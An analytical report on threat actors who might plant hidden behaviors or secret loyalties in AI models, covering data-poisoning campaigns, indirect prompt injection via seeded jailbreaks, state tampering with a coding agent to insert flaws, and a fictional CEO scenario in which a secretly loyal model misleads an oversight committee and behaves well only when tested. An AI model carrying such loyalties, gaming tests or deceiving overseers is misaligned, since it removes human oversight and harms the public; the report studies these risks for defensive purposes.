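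According to The Stack, Pliny attributed a similar episode with another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, to the model's search tool, which found text that Pliny had put online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoning too, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering but is not itself changed. Simonovich added that the trick would become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories, which is what Figueroa and Pliny think happened with R1.

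Even if they are right, Pliny may not have aimed at R1. People use public collections of jailbreaks to jailbreak models, and a developer that copies large parts of GitHub would pick up such a collection without anyone intending it. But Pliny did talk in the Qwen case about having seeded the internet on purpose. The R1 case is probably the best public candidate for an outsider's influence on a leading model, but it doesn't establish that someone planned a hidden behavior and succeeded in planting it.

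It is more useful as evidence about motive. The Stack describes Pliny as having an almost cult following, and each successful jailbreak adds to it. This took little extra effort, since Pliny was publishing jailbreaks anyway. A person who wants attention and can get it this easily will keep trying for as long as it is fun.

### Campaigns to make the models worse

Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, aims to damage AI models through their training data. Futurism reported that it asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' data-collecting programs to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. The project's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about machine intelligence and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." One member told The Register that weapons are the only option left because regulation can't stop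 a technology that has already spread around the world.

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, Poison Fountain was inspired by research on how little malicious data an attack needs. Anthropic had weighed the risk that publishing such findings would encourage attacks. It published them partly because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

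Poison Fountain is trying to make models worse, which is sabotage rather than subversion in Banerjee and Aarne's terms. Souly and colleagues' result only partly applies to this goal, because they taught models to connect one rare phrase with one strange response, and nothing else in the training data contradicted that connection. A campaign to make a model generally worse at programming has to counteract an enormous amount of working code, and probably needs far more than 250 documents. The developer's ordinary programming tests would also probably detect any large drop in ability. Futurism left open how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the faulty code.

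Another campaign had some visible success in June 2026, when the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) traced the story partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit community that invents stories for AI models to absorb, and partly to the AI misreading several sources. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison and dates its start to January.

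DuckDuckGo's feature uses other companies' models to summarize search results. The models most likely took the rabies story from those results when they answered, and nobody has shown that it was in their training data. The volunteers got their headline without planting anything in a model, so a planted behavior would add less for them, much as it adds less for thieves who can use ordinary malware. If an invented story can reach a search summary almost at once, a group that wants attention has little reason to wait six months for a training run that its work may have no effect on.

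People join this wider movement for different reasons. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who object to companies training on their work and use a tool called Nightshade, which makes small changes to images so that AI systems learn less from them. These artists are acting more to protect their work than to attack AI systems. The article also notes that AI companies clean and review their data. It presents the systems used by hospitals and banks as a greater concern, since these often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. If corrupted text makes a medical assistant give bad advice about an illness, it harms patients, while the activists gain almost nothing and may never hear about it.

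### Why most attempts may fail

Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist organizations as moderately likely to try to tamper with a model, but less likely than states to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills push these groups toward crude poisoning of public datasets, which developers can detect and counter more easily. Foreign groups also risk retaliation that could destroy them, and domestic ones risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne infer the rating from the groups' motives and abilities, and cite no case of a terrorist group trying it.

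A propagandist would most like to plant a steady bias, which is also one of the easiest behaviors to find if somebody thinks to ask about the subject. The tests that Banerjee and Aarne mention cover American political bias and the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so a slant toward a small separatist movement might go unexamined for a long time.

Finding a slant is also easier than removing it. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers struggle to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and that post-training can suppress the obvious signs while subtler ones persist. A group whose propaganda biased a model could cost the developer a lot of money once the bias was discovered, even if the propaganda had persuaded hardly anyone.

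Filtering makes it harder to get that far. If a developer's filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to supply 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation like this to argue that filters must be extraordinarily accurate, since even 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of a frontier model's training text. But the volunteers have to write and publish a thousand times as much, and the more they publish, the more likely someone is to notice a pattern. They also learn very little from failure, because they don't see which documents the developer kept and, if Romano's six months is about right, they get perhaps two tries a year.

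An insider could avoid much of this, but few people both hold an extreme ideology and can reach the training process. An attacker could appeal to the ordinary self-interest of most people with access, but fanatics are rare anywhere. If one person in 10,000 held views extreme enough to act on, the chance of finding at least one among the 2,000 people in Banerjee's highest count of potential principals would be about 18%. At one in 1,000 it would be about 86%, so the argument depends heavily on how extreme the views have to be and on whether insiders resemble everyone else. Hiring and background checks probably screen out supporters of terrorist groups, but they may be less effective at screening out people hostile to AI itself. The Register's anonymous source said that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies, though the claim is hard to check.

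Ideologues also have to plant something more complicated than loyalty to a person. A model that serves a particular person can work out what that person wants, or ask, but a model meant to hold a worldview has to learn it well enough to apply it correctly in situations that nobody foresaw. A movement with a strong leader could have the model serve the leader instead. A loose online movement has no obvious person to choose, and its members would probably argue about who it should be.

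### What AI tools change

Small groups may become more skilled. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to give terrorist groups hacking abilities that once required a state's resources. They describe a shift toward "quantity over quality," in which many moderately skilled attackers add up to a larger risk even though each remains less sophisticated than a state. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance of planting a hidden behavior, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

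The 100 groups' attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because all the groups would face the same few developers, and a filter that stops one crude attempt will probably stop most others like it. The successes might also be minor, such as a chatbot that repeats a silly story about a politician. So 63% is too high an estimate of the chance that a group plants anything serious.

AI tools make it much cheaper to write 250,000 documents, but a developer may still discard them all. The tools would help a small group far more if they enabled the group to break into a developer's systems, where it could see the filters and perhaps reach the post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorists' chances as low because terrorists have limited skills and budgets, and a tool that let a few people do the work of a state's hacking team would make up for much of what they lack.

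## The view that rival states are the likeliest attackers

States already have the hacking teams, money and patience that small groups lack. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the attackers most likely to tamper with a frontier model. They rate insiders, much like terrorist organizations, as moderately likely to attack, and doubt that the AI systems of the time could tamper with a model to pursue their own aims.

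A rival government might want secrets, an advantage in battle or the ability to damage infrastructure, and a tampered model could help with any of these. It can also keep a team working on one target for years, and it has a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Banerjee and Aarne add that states have run similar operations before. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm used against a nuclear program, and Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems.

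This record is better evidence of motive than of method, because neither operation changed what an AI model had learned. The real case Banerjee and Aarne give of tampering with a leading model is Pliny the Liberator, who worked alone. They also thought then that states were unlikely to bother making AI models worse, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build advanced AI and weapons programs did not yet depend on it. Their ranking is partly a forecast, since they would worry much more about states during such a race.

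### One coding agent or thousands of break-ins

In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent billions of dollars looking for zero-days and slipping backdoors into thousands of codebases. This works, but each target takes separate work, and defenders often fix a flaw before the operatives can use it or soon after they do.

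By then a handful of coding agents write most American software. The operatives get into the company that makes one of them and tamper with the agent's training so that it leaves exploitable flaws in software it recognizes as American. Within weeks of the agent's release, millions of engineers are using it. Banks, defense contractors and government agencies install the flawed software themselves.

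Tampering with the coding agent can cost less per victim than ordinary hacking, but only if it opens up enough organizations that the intelligence service cares about. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary intrusion costs $2 million to attempt and works half the time, so each success costs $4 million on average. Tampering with the agent costs $300 million per attempt and works one time in ten, so each success costs $3 billion. If a success opens up 3,000 organizations and the service cares about all of them, each costs $1 million. If it cares about only 200, each costs $15 million, and breaking into them one at a time would be cheaper. The two methods cost the same at 750 organizations.

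The scenario is convincing mainly for a state that wants to do large-scale damage. A government preparing for war might want access to thousands of power companies, ports and banks, but one that wants to read the mail of 40 foreign ministries has no use for most of the access the coding agent would give it.

Tampering with one agent also means a single discovery can end the whole operation. An intelligence service with 1,000 separate intrusions usually loses them a few at a time, but in the scenario the developer finds the tampering after nine months and everyone starts replacing the code. The replacement could take years, and the operatives might keep some access during that time.

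The attackers also have to find the flaws the agent has left, preferably before anyone else does, because criminals and other countries' spies could also use a hole in a bank's login system. American organizations could have a different company's model review the agent's code. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, which would reduce what an attacker could gain from any one of them.

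### Intelligence, weapons and public opinion

A tampered model could also affect what a rival's officials believe. Banerjee and Aarne mention intelligence tools that consistently underestimate an adversary's abilities, and policy briefings that favor the adversary's interests. Suppose an analyst asks a model to condense 300 reports on a country's missile production, and the summary leaves out the four that mention a new factory. If this delays a decision on missile defenses by a year, the country has gained time that it could not have gained by stealing documents.

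But the country may never learn whether the omission had any effect. Another analyst might have read the four reports, satellite photographs might show the factory, or officials might ignore the briefing. A spy who steals a document can at least read it and judge its value.

Models also give skewed advice without tampering. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested a DeepSeek model on more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that its preferences resembled those of other models that tend to escalate. This looks like a side effect of training, especially since it is hard to see what Beijing would gain by making foreign officials more aggressive.

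A state that plants a hidden flaw in an enemy's weapons gains almost nothing from it until a war starts. If the enemy's drones then refused to fire at vehicles with a certain marking, the flaw could save many lives on the attacker's side and perhaps decide a battle. But the attacker can't use the flaw to deter the enemy, as it could use a missile, because the enemy would fix the drones as soon as it heard about the flaw. The enemy's soldiers would also become suspicious once their drones had spared the same kind of vehicle several times. The attacker would therefore get most of the benefit early in a war that may never happen, and only if the enemy had not replaced the drones' software by then.

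Secrecy may add less to influence over the public than to any other payoff. China can already export models that follow the Chinese Communist Party's line under published rules, and any government can put propaganda on the web. Banerjee and Aarne imagine every American citizen and government employee relying on a model that favors the party. In that scenario, V, the payoff beyond the best alternative, includes only what the hidden bias would add to these existing methods.

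### What the CIA gained from Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies have put great effort into weakening a product that other governments trusted. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes, and sold secure versions to friendly governments. Miller (2020) revealed the details in *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on the two agencies' classified internal histories.

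The CIA and its German partner paid about $5.75 million for the company, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates their joint ownership from June 12, 1970, and the CIA's sole ownership from June 30, 1994. The CIA bought out the Germans for $17 million, which only moved money from one partner to the other.

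The purchase price was only part of the cost. In 1960, for example, the CIA had agreed to pay the company's founder $855,000 to keep his best machines away from countries the United States did not approve of. But the company also made money for years. Its sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the agencies spent the profits on other operations. By the mid-1990s, the company needed American money to stay in business.

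In return, the United States could read a large part of the world's diplomatic traffic. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded came from Crypto's machines. American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on the machines during the Iran–Iraq War. They could read 80% to 90% of Iran's communications. The share would probably have been below 10% if Iran had used secure machines.

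The operation lasted until 2018, 48 years after the purchase, and survived several scares. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know the machines were rigged. It released him nine months later for $1 million, which German intelligence secretly provided, and he began telling reporters about his suspicions. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. The Germans decided that the risk of exposure was too great and left. The CIA, which had access to much the same intelligence, judged the operation worth the risk and carried on alone.

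The agencies' histories probably make the operation look better than it was, since the people who wrote them worked for its owners. Still, they are strong evidence that a state will pay for a hidden weakness in a product and maintain it for decades. They also show that democracies, like dictatorships, have this motive.

Crypto AG had two limits that might also apply to AI models. The Soviet Union and China, the main targets of American intelligence, never bought the machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. The United States also had to be careful about using what it learned, because acting on it could expose the source. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin, which increased Iran's suspicions about its own machines. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) raises the question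 of how much American officials knew about atrocities by South American dictatorships that used the machines.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a Crypto AG machine only had to produce weak codes, while a model with a broad secret loyalty has to judge what its principal would want. The CIA also owned the company it was corrupting, so the closest modern parallel is a government with power over AI companies in its own country, whose models people in other countries choose to use.

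### What tests of Chinese models have found

American politicians worry that China might plant hidden behaviors in AI models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compared them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. It also warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

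Several public tests have found odd or slanted behavior in Chinese models, but none has shown that anyone secretly planted it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The censorship test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

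The actual percentages are less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 model followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

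This censorship is open. A published Chinese regulation requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values," and anyone can see the result by asking about a sensitive subject. The difference between languages also suggests that the developers are mostly following rules meant for Chinese readers, since a slant intended to win over Americans would presumably be strongest in English.

Foreign developers who build on Chinese models may or may not pass on the censorship, and Beijing has little control over whether they do. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the evidence. But in the tests for the Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers struggled to remove the official guidance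 from models they had built on Chinese ones.

CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Chinese intelligence could exploit this weakness, but so could any criminal, and it more likely comes from neglected security training than from a plan. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, a newer model from another Chinese company.

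That assessment covered capability, security and safeguards, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier covered capability and cost. Neither reported a test for censorship or planted behavior, so they can't resolve the House committee's concern about what ordinary evaluations miss.

A test by the security company CrowdStrike came closer to the 2028 scenario because it examined code. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike's researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied a phrase about who would use the code. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

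R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. Its code also got worse when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. An AI model graded the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Grading errors could affect the exact figures, but they could create the whole pattern only if they differed from phrase to phrase.

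CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, although Beijing might well want Uyghur and Tibetan groups to have insecure software. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. Sabotage also seems unlikely because R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, and a saboteur would hardly want the model to turn away so many of the people it was meant to harm.

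CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a similar spillover, in which R1 used party slogans when answering questions about culture and tourism. If CrowdStrike is right, the insecure code is a side effect of overt censorship, but a Tibetan power company that used the code would be just as exposed as if someone had planted the flaws.

A more recent result looks more suspicious. Arghire (2026) reported in October, in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organization than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it wrote an application for a US defense contractor. The coding agent in the 2028 scenario discriminates in the same way.

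The difference could still be a side effect of training. A model trained on a lot of hostile writing about the American military might treat a defense contractor the way R1 seems to treat Falun Gong. Investigators couldn't tell from the code alone whether anyone intended the difference. They would need the training data or testimony from people who worked on the model. The difference would also be a crude means of attack. If 20 of every 100 programs normally had a serious flaw, a 19% increase would raise the number to about 24, and Chinese intelligence would still have to find the flawed programs.

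### Russia's Pravda network

The clearest sign of a state-backed attempt to influence other countries' models comes from Russia. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites started in April 2022, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi and Blachez argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that these articles are aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

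Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories 33% of the time, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on the network's claims, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood.

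They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for not separating false claims a chatbot repeated from those it flagged as disinformation. These choices could explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%, although the two studies also used different chatbots and questions.

The citations came almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots, which could search the web, used Pravda's articles because they found little else. If they are right, the network didn't need to change the models. Testing the chatbots with web search turned off would better show whether they had picked up any of the network's claims in training.

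The two explanations also overlap. Alyukov and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that people can create such gaps artificially. A propagandist who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia can be the only source on it, and one who publishes millions of articles can invent many such stories. But the laboratory story can only influence people who ask about the laboratory.

In a later audit in 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, the Ukrainian outlet Mezha reported. Sadeghi attributed the rise to chatbots using live search results to answer questions they would previously have declined.

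The Pravda network therefore seems to have had some success at misleading search tools, but nobody has shown that its apparent attempt at data poisoning worked. Developers can also easily block known sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Russia may therefore keep paying for the network, and the people who run it can profit, even if the government gets very little.

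### Reasons for a state to choose something else

A state that gets caught tampering with an American company's model risks sanctions and retaliation. China would have more to lose if it planted a backdoor in its own companies' models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and says Chinese companies are starting to make money from it. A proven backdoor in one model could drive customers away from all Chinese models.

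This risk is much smaller if China tampers with an American model, because exposure might then hurt the American developer's sales. In the 2028 scenario, Chinese companies gain customers after the discovery. China could try to tamper with the model from outside by publishing text for the developer to collect, but it couldn't be sure of the result. Hacking the company or recruiting one of its employees would probably improve China's chances.

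Even a rich intelligence service has a limited number of zero-days. Using one risks revealing it, and Banerjee and Aarne think states may not want to waste one on a low-priority target. A service might save a zero-day for attacking a missile base rather than use it on a tampering attempt that will probably fail.

AI may make such tools less scarce. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, could exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The model achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 57% for the best American model in the test, and it never refused. CAISI has since used the same 41 tasks for a preliminary estimate of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The tasks start from known flaws, so they don't measure how well a model can discover zero-days. But an intelligence service that can exploit known flaws faster has less need of secret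 ones.

Cheaper tools would also help with ordinary hacking, so they don't necessarily make tampering more attractive. In the earlier example, if AI cut the cost of breaking into an organization from $4 million to $1 million but left the cost of tampering unchanged, the break-even point would rise from 750 organizations to 3,000. States and other hostile actors already use chatbots to find vulnerabilities and write deceptive emails, and Alyukov and colleagues think these routine uses may do more damage than propaganda in chatbots.

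A state could also steal a model's weights, which would immediately give it a working frontier model. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, so a theft might save China roughly that much time. This advantage would fade as Chinese developers caught up. They can also get some of it without breaking in, by extracting capabilities from American models, which the House committee believes accounts for much of China's apparent progress.

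An intelligence service that has broken into a developer's systems could both steal the weights and tamper with the model. But tampering gives the developer another chance to notice the intrusion, and the service may then be unable to steal next year's model. The planted behavior therefore has to be worth more than the later thefts it puts at risk. That is hard to achieve in peacetime, when stolen models and documents are useful every year. A government that expects a war soon might accept the risk, because a planted behavior might help it shut down an enemy's power grid and stolen weights would not. However, it could also prepare for that by hacking the power companies directly.

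## The view that company and government leaders dominate the risk

Someone who wants to seize power at home has always needed help from a great many people, most of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for that help. If they are right, a secretly loyal model could be worth more to the head of an AI company than any planted behavior would be to a thief or a foreign spy. A government that wants to shut down an enemy's power grid, for example, already has several ways to do it.

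### Seizing power without supporters

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, stall or strike. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. Soldiers in established democracies are also reluctant to break the law, and they expect other soldiers to be reluctant too.

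AI systems could eventually do all these people's jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. A small group could use such systems to replace people with AI that openly obeys the group. It could also plant a secret loyalty in AI that others trust, or keep the most capable models to itself. Only the secret loyalty is a planted behavior, but openly obedient AI and exclusive access would make a secret loyalty much easier to plant.

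Davidson suggests that loyal systems might need to make up only 10% of a robot army to carry out a coup, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they all expect it to. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won.

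Davidson knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and because an army buys from several manufacturers, they would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers, and one AI company might pull so far ahead that its models design most of an army's systems.

A coup leader with loyal AI could also keep more of the power. A general who takes over with the help of other generals has to keep rewarding them, and any of them might turn on him. *AI-enabled coups* describes a ruler who replaces even his closest allies with AI systems and stays in power indefinitely. If his country led the world in AI, he might control much of the rest of the world too, a far larger gain than any ransom or stolen document.

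### Why executives are well placed

Banerjee worries about company leaders because of their access as well as what they could gain. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the systems that train a company's models, use internal versions that don't refuse requests, and get around security and monitoring requirements. They will also be among the last people to lose their jobs to AI. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, many of the engineers who might have noticed something odd will have left.

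Automation also reduces the number of people who have to keep the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer needed for a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 36% with 20 engineers and 90% with two. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They expected it to become much easier for a chief executive whose AI workforce could do everything without human help, including passing the loyalty on to later models.

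Heads of state command armies, but company leaders have the best models by default. To get those models for themselves, heads of state would have to intervene heavily in a company's affairs.

### Kastner's scenario

In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner tells a detailed story of a takeover by an executive. The story borrows its timeline from *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario of very fast AI progress.

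The story begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional company with hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. The chief executive founded it to cure diseases and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic about AI soon and perhaps nationalize the company. In August he uses his authority and an unmonitored version of the company's model to make its future models secretly loyal to him. He plans to decide later whether and how to use them.

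The president sets up an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access and has only one vote among several. But the committee relies on advice from a model that secretly works for the chief executive. When other members consider seizing power themselves, the model exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it.

In early 2028 OpenBrain and its model persuade the government to combine all the country's AI computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Suspicious rivals demand to audit OpenBrain's model, but their weaker models find nothing, and their complaints look like envy. The model then spreads through the economy, government and military. It designs autonomous weapons software with hidden flaws that the Pentagon doesn't detect.

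The model also writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes favorable stories about him and quietly undermines his rivals. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him as an adviser. He could now use the weapons to stage a military coup but doesn't need to, because he gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people. China's diplomats start negotiating with him before they meet the president.

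At first he fears losing control of his company, and only later does he come to believe that he should lead humanity. An executive might therefore plant a secret loyalty as insurance, without any plan to become a dictator. Far more people would probably do that than would set out to overthrow a government.

The story assumes that OpenBrain can give its models the goals it chooses, but that nobody can reliably check what goals they have. Kastner admits that these two assumptions are in tension and that many AI safety researchers doubt the first. The story also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive wants power badly enough to act. Kastner leaves readers to judge how likely that last assumption is.

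People inside AI companies have worried about something similar. Kastner quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that can do most things people can). He opposed any structure that would let one person become a dictator if they chose to. The email shows that founders took this possibility seriously, but not that any of them wanted to become a dictator.

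### How likely such a takeover is

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over for themselves. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 50% chance would therefore put the overall probability at 1% to 10%. The estimate covers only a single executive, and adding small groups would raise it. It also includes takeovers that don't involve a planted behavior.

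Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up." He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will control extremely capable AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that a leader would do something as serious as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggests giving two such steps a 40% chance each, or 16% together, which he treats as roughly in line with his estimate. He also wonders whether 10% is too low, because either a company leader or a head of state could stage the coup. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with him, gives the same 10% for the next 30 years.

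There have been no AI-enabled coups, so neither estimate is based on past cases. The estimates also aren't independent, because Kastner relied heavily on the work of Davidson and his colleagues, and Davidson commented on the scenario. Both show that some of the people who have thought most about these takeovers consider them plausible, but they don't measure the risk of secret loyalties.

### Promoting products and passing tests

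An AI company could also plant a behavior for ordinary business reasons, such as making its assistant secretly favor the company's own products. If 100 million people a year asked for shopping advice, the bias changed one purchase in 100, and each extra sale earned $20, the company would make $20 million a year. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The company could advertise openly instead, and it might lose more than $20 million if customers discovered the bias.

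Some models seem to protect their makers' reputations. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, wording the requests in 25 ways. They then compared how favorably each model treated its own maker and the other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own makers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of doing so.

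The effect was too subtle to notice in a normal conversation. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means always praising xAI and criticizing everyone else. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended this, caused it by accident, or had nothing to do with it. Even a company that intended it would gain only slightly better publicity.

Cheating on a test can be worth much more, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. The company equipped about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015 and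 pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

Volkswagen gained roughly what it would have spent on making the cars clean, or the sales it would have lost by not offering them. If the software saved $300 per car (an invented figure), it saved about $3.3 billion. By 2020 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

An AI company could make a similar choice if a government refused to let it sell a model that failed a safety test. A model that recognized the test and behaved well only during it might save the company months of work, which could be worth billions of dollars in a close race with a competitor. Volkswagen shows that people in a large, respectable company can act on this serious motive. But Volkswagen's software could only help it sell cars. A secretly loyal model that passed the same test could serve its principal for years in ways that nobody had planned.

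### Grok and Elon Musk

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its own opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X, Musk's social network, for what Musk had written. This is presumably the model that Kwon and colleagues had in mind when they mentioned one that consulted a particular person's views.

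xAI said it hadn't meant this to happen. According to the company, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to agree with them. xAI then told Grok in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, to rely on independent analysis instead.

The explanation is plausible. Grok ran the searches where users could see them, and someone trying to hide a loyalty would be unlikely to allow that. Other models also lean toward the person in charge when nobody has told them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from different companies how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as research and marketing. Cutting the projects would raise the year's income, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if that income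 reached a target. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version instructed the model to be objective.

When the company was about to narrowly miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up gave a clearer result. Models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 12.2% when the bonus was the chief executive's own and 4.2% when it was another executive's. Three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive. So and Imas ran the main tests in April 2026, partly on models that were already old. Still, a model can favor a powerful person just because it has been told whom it works for.

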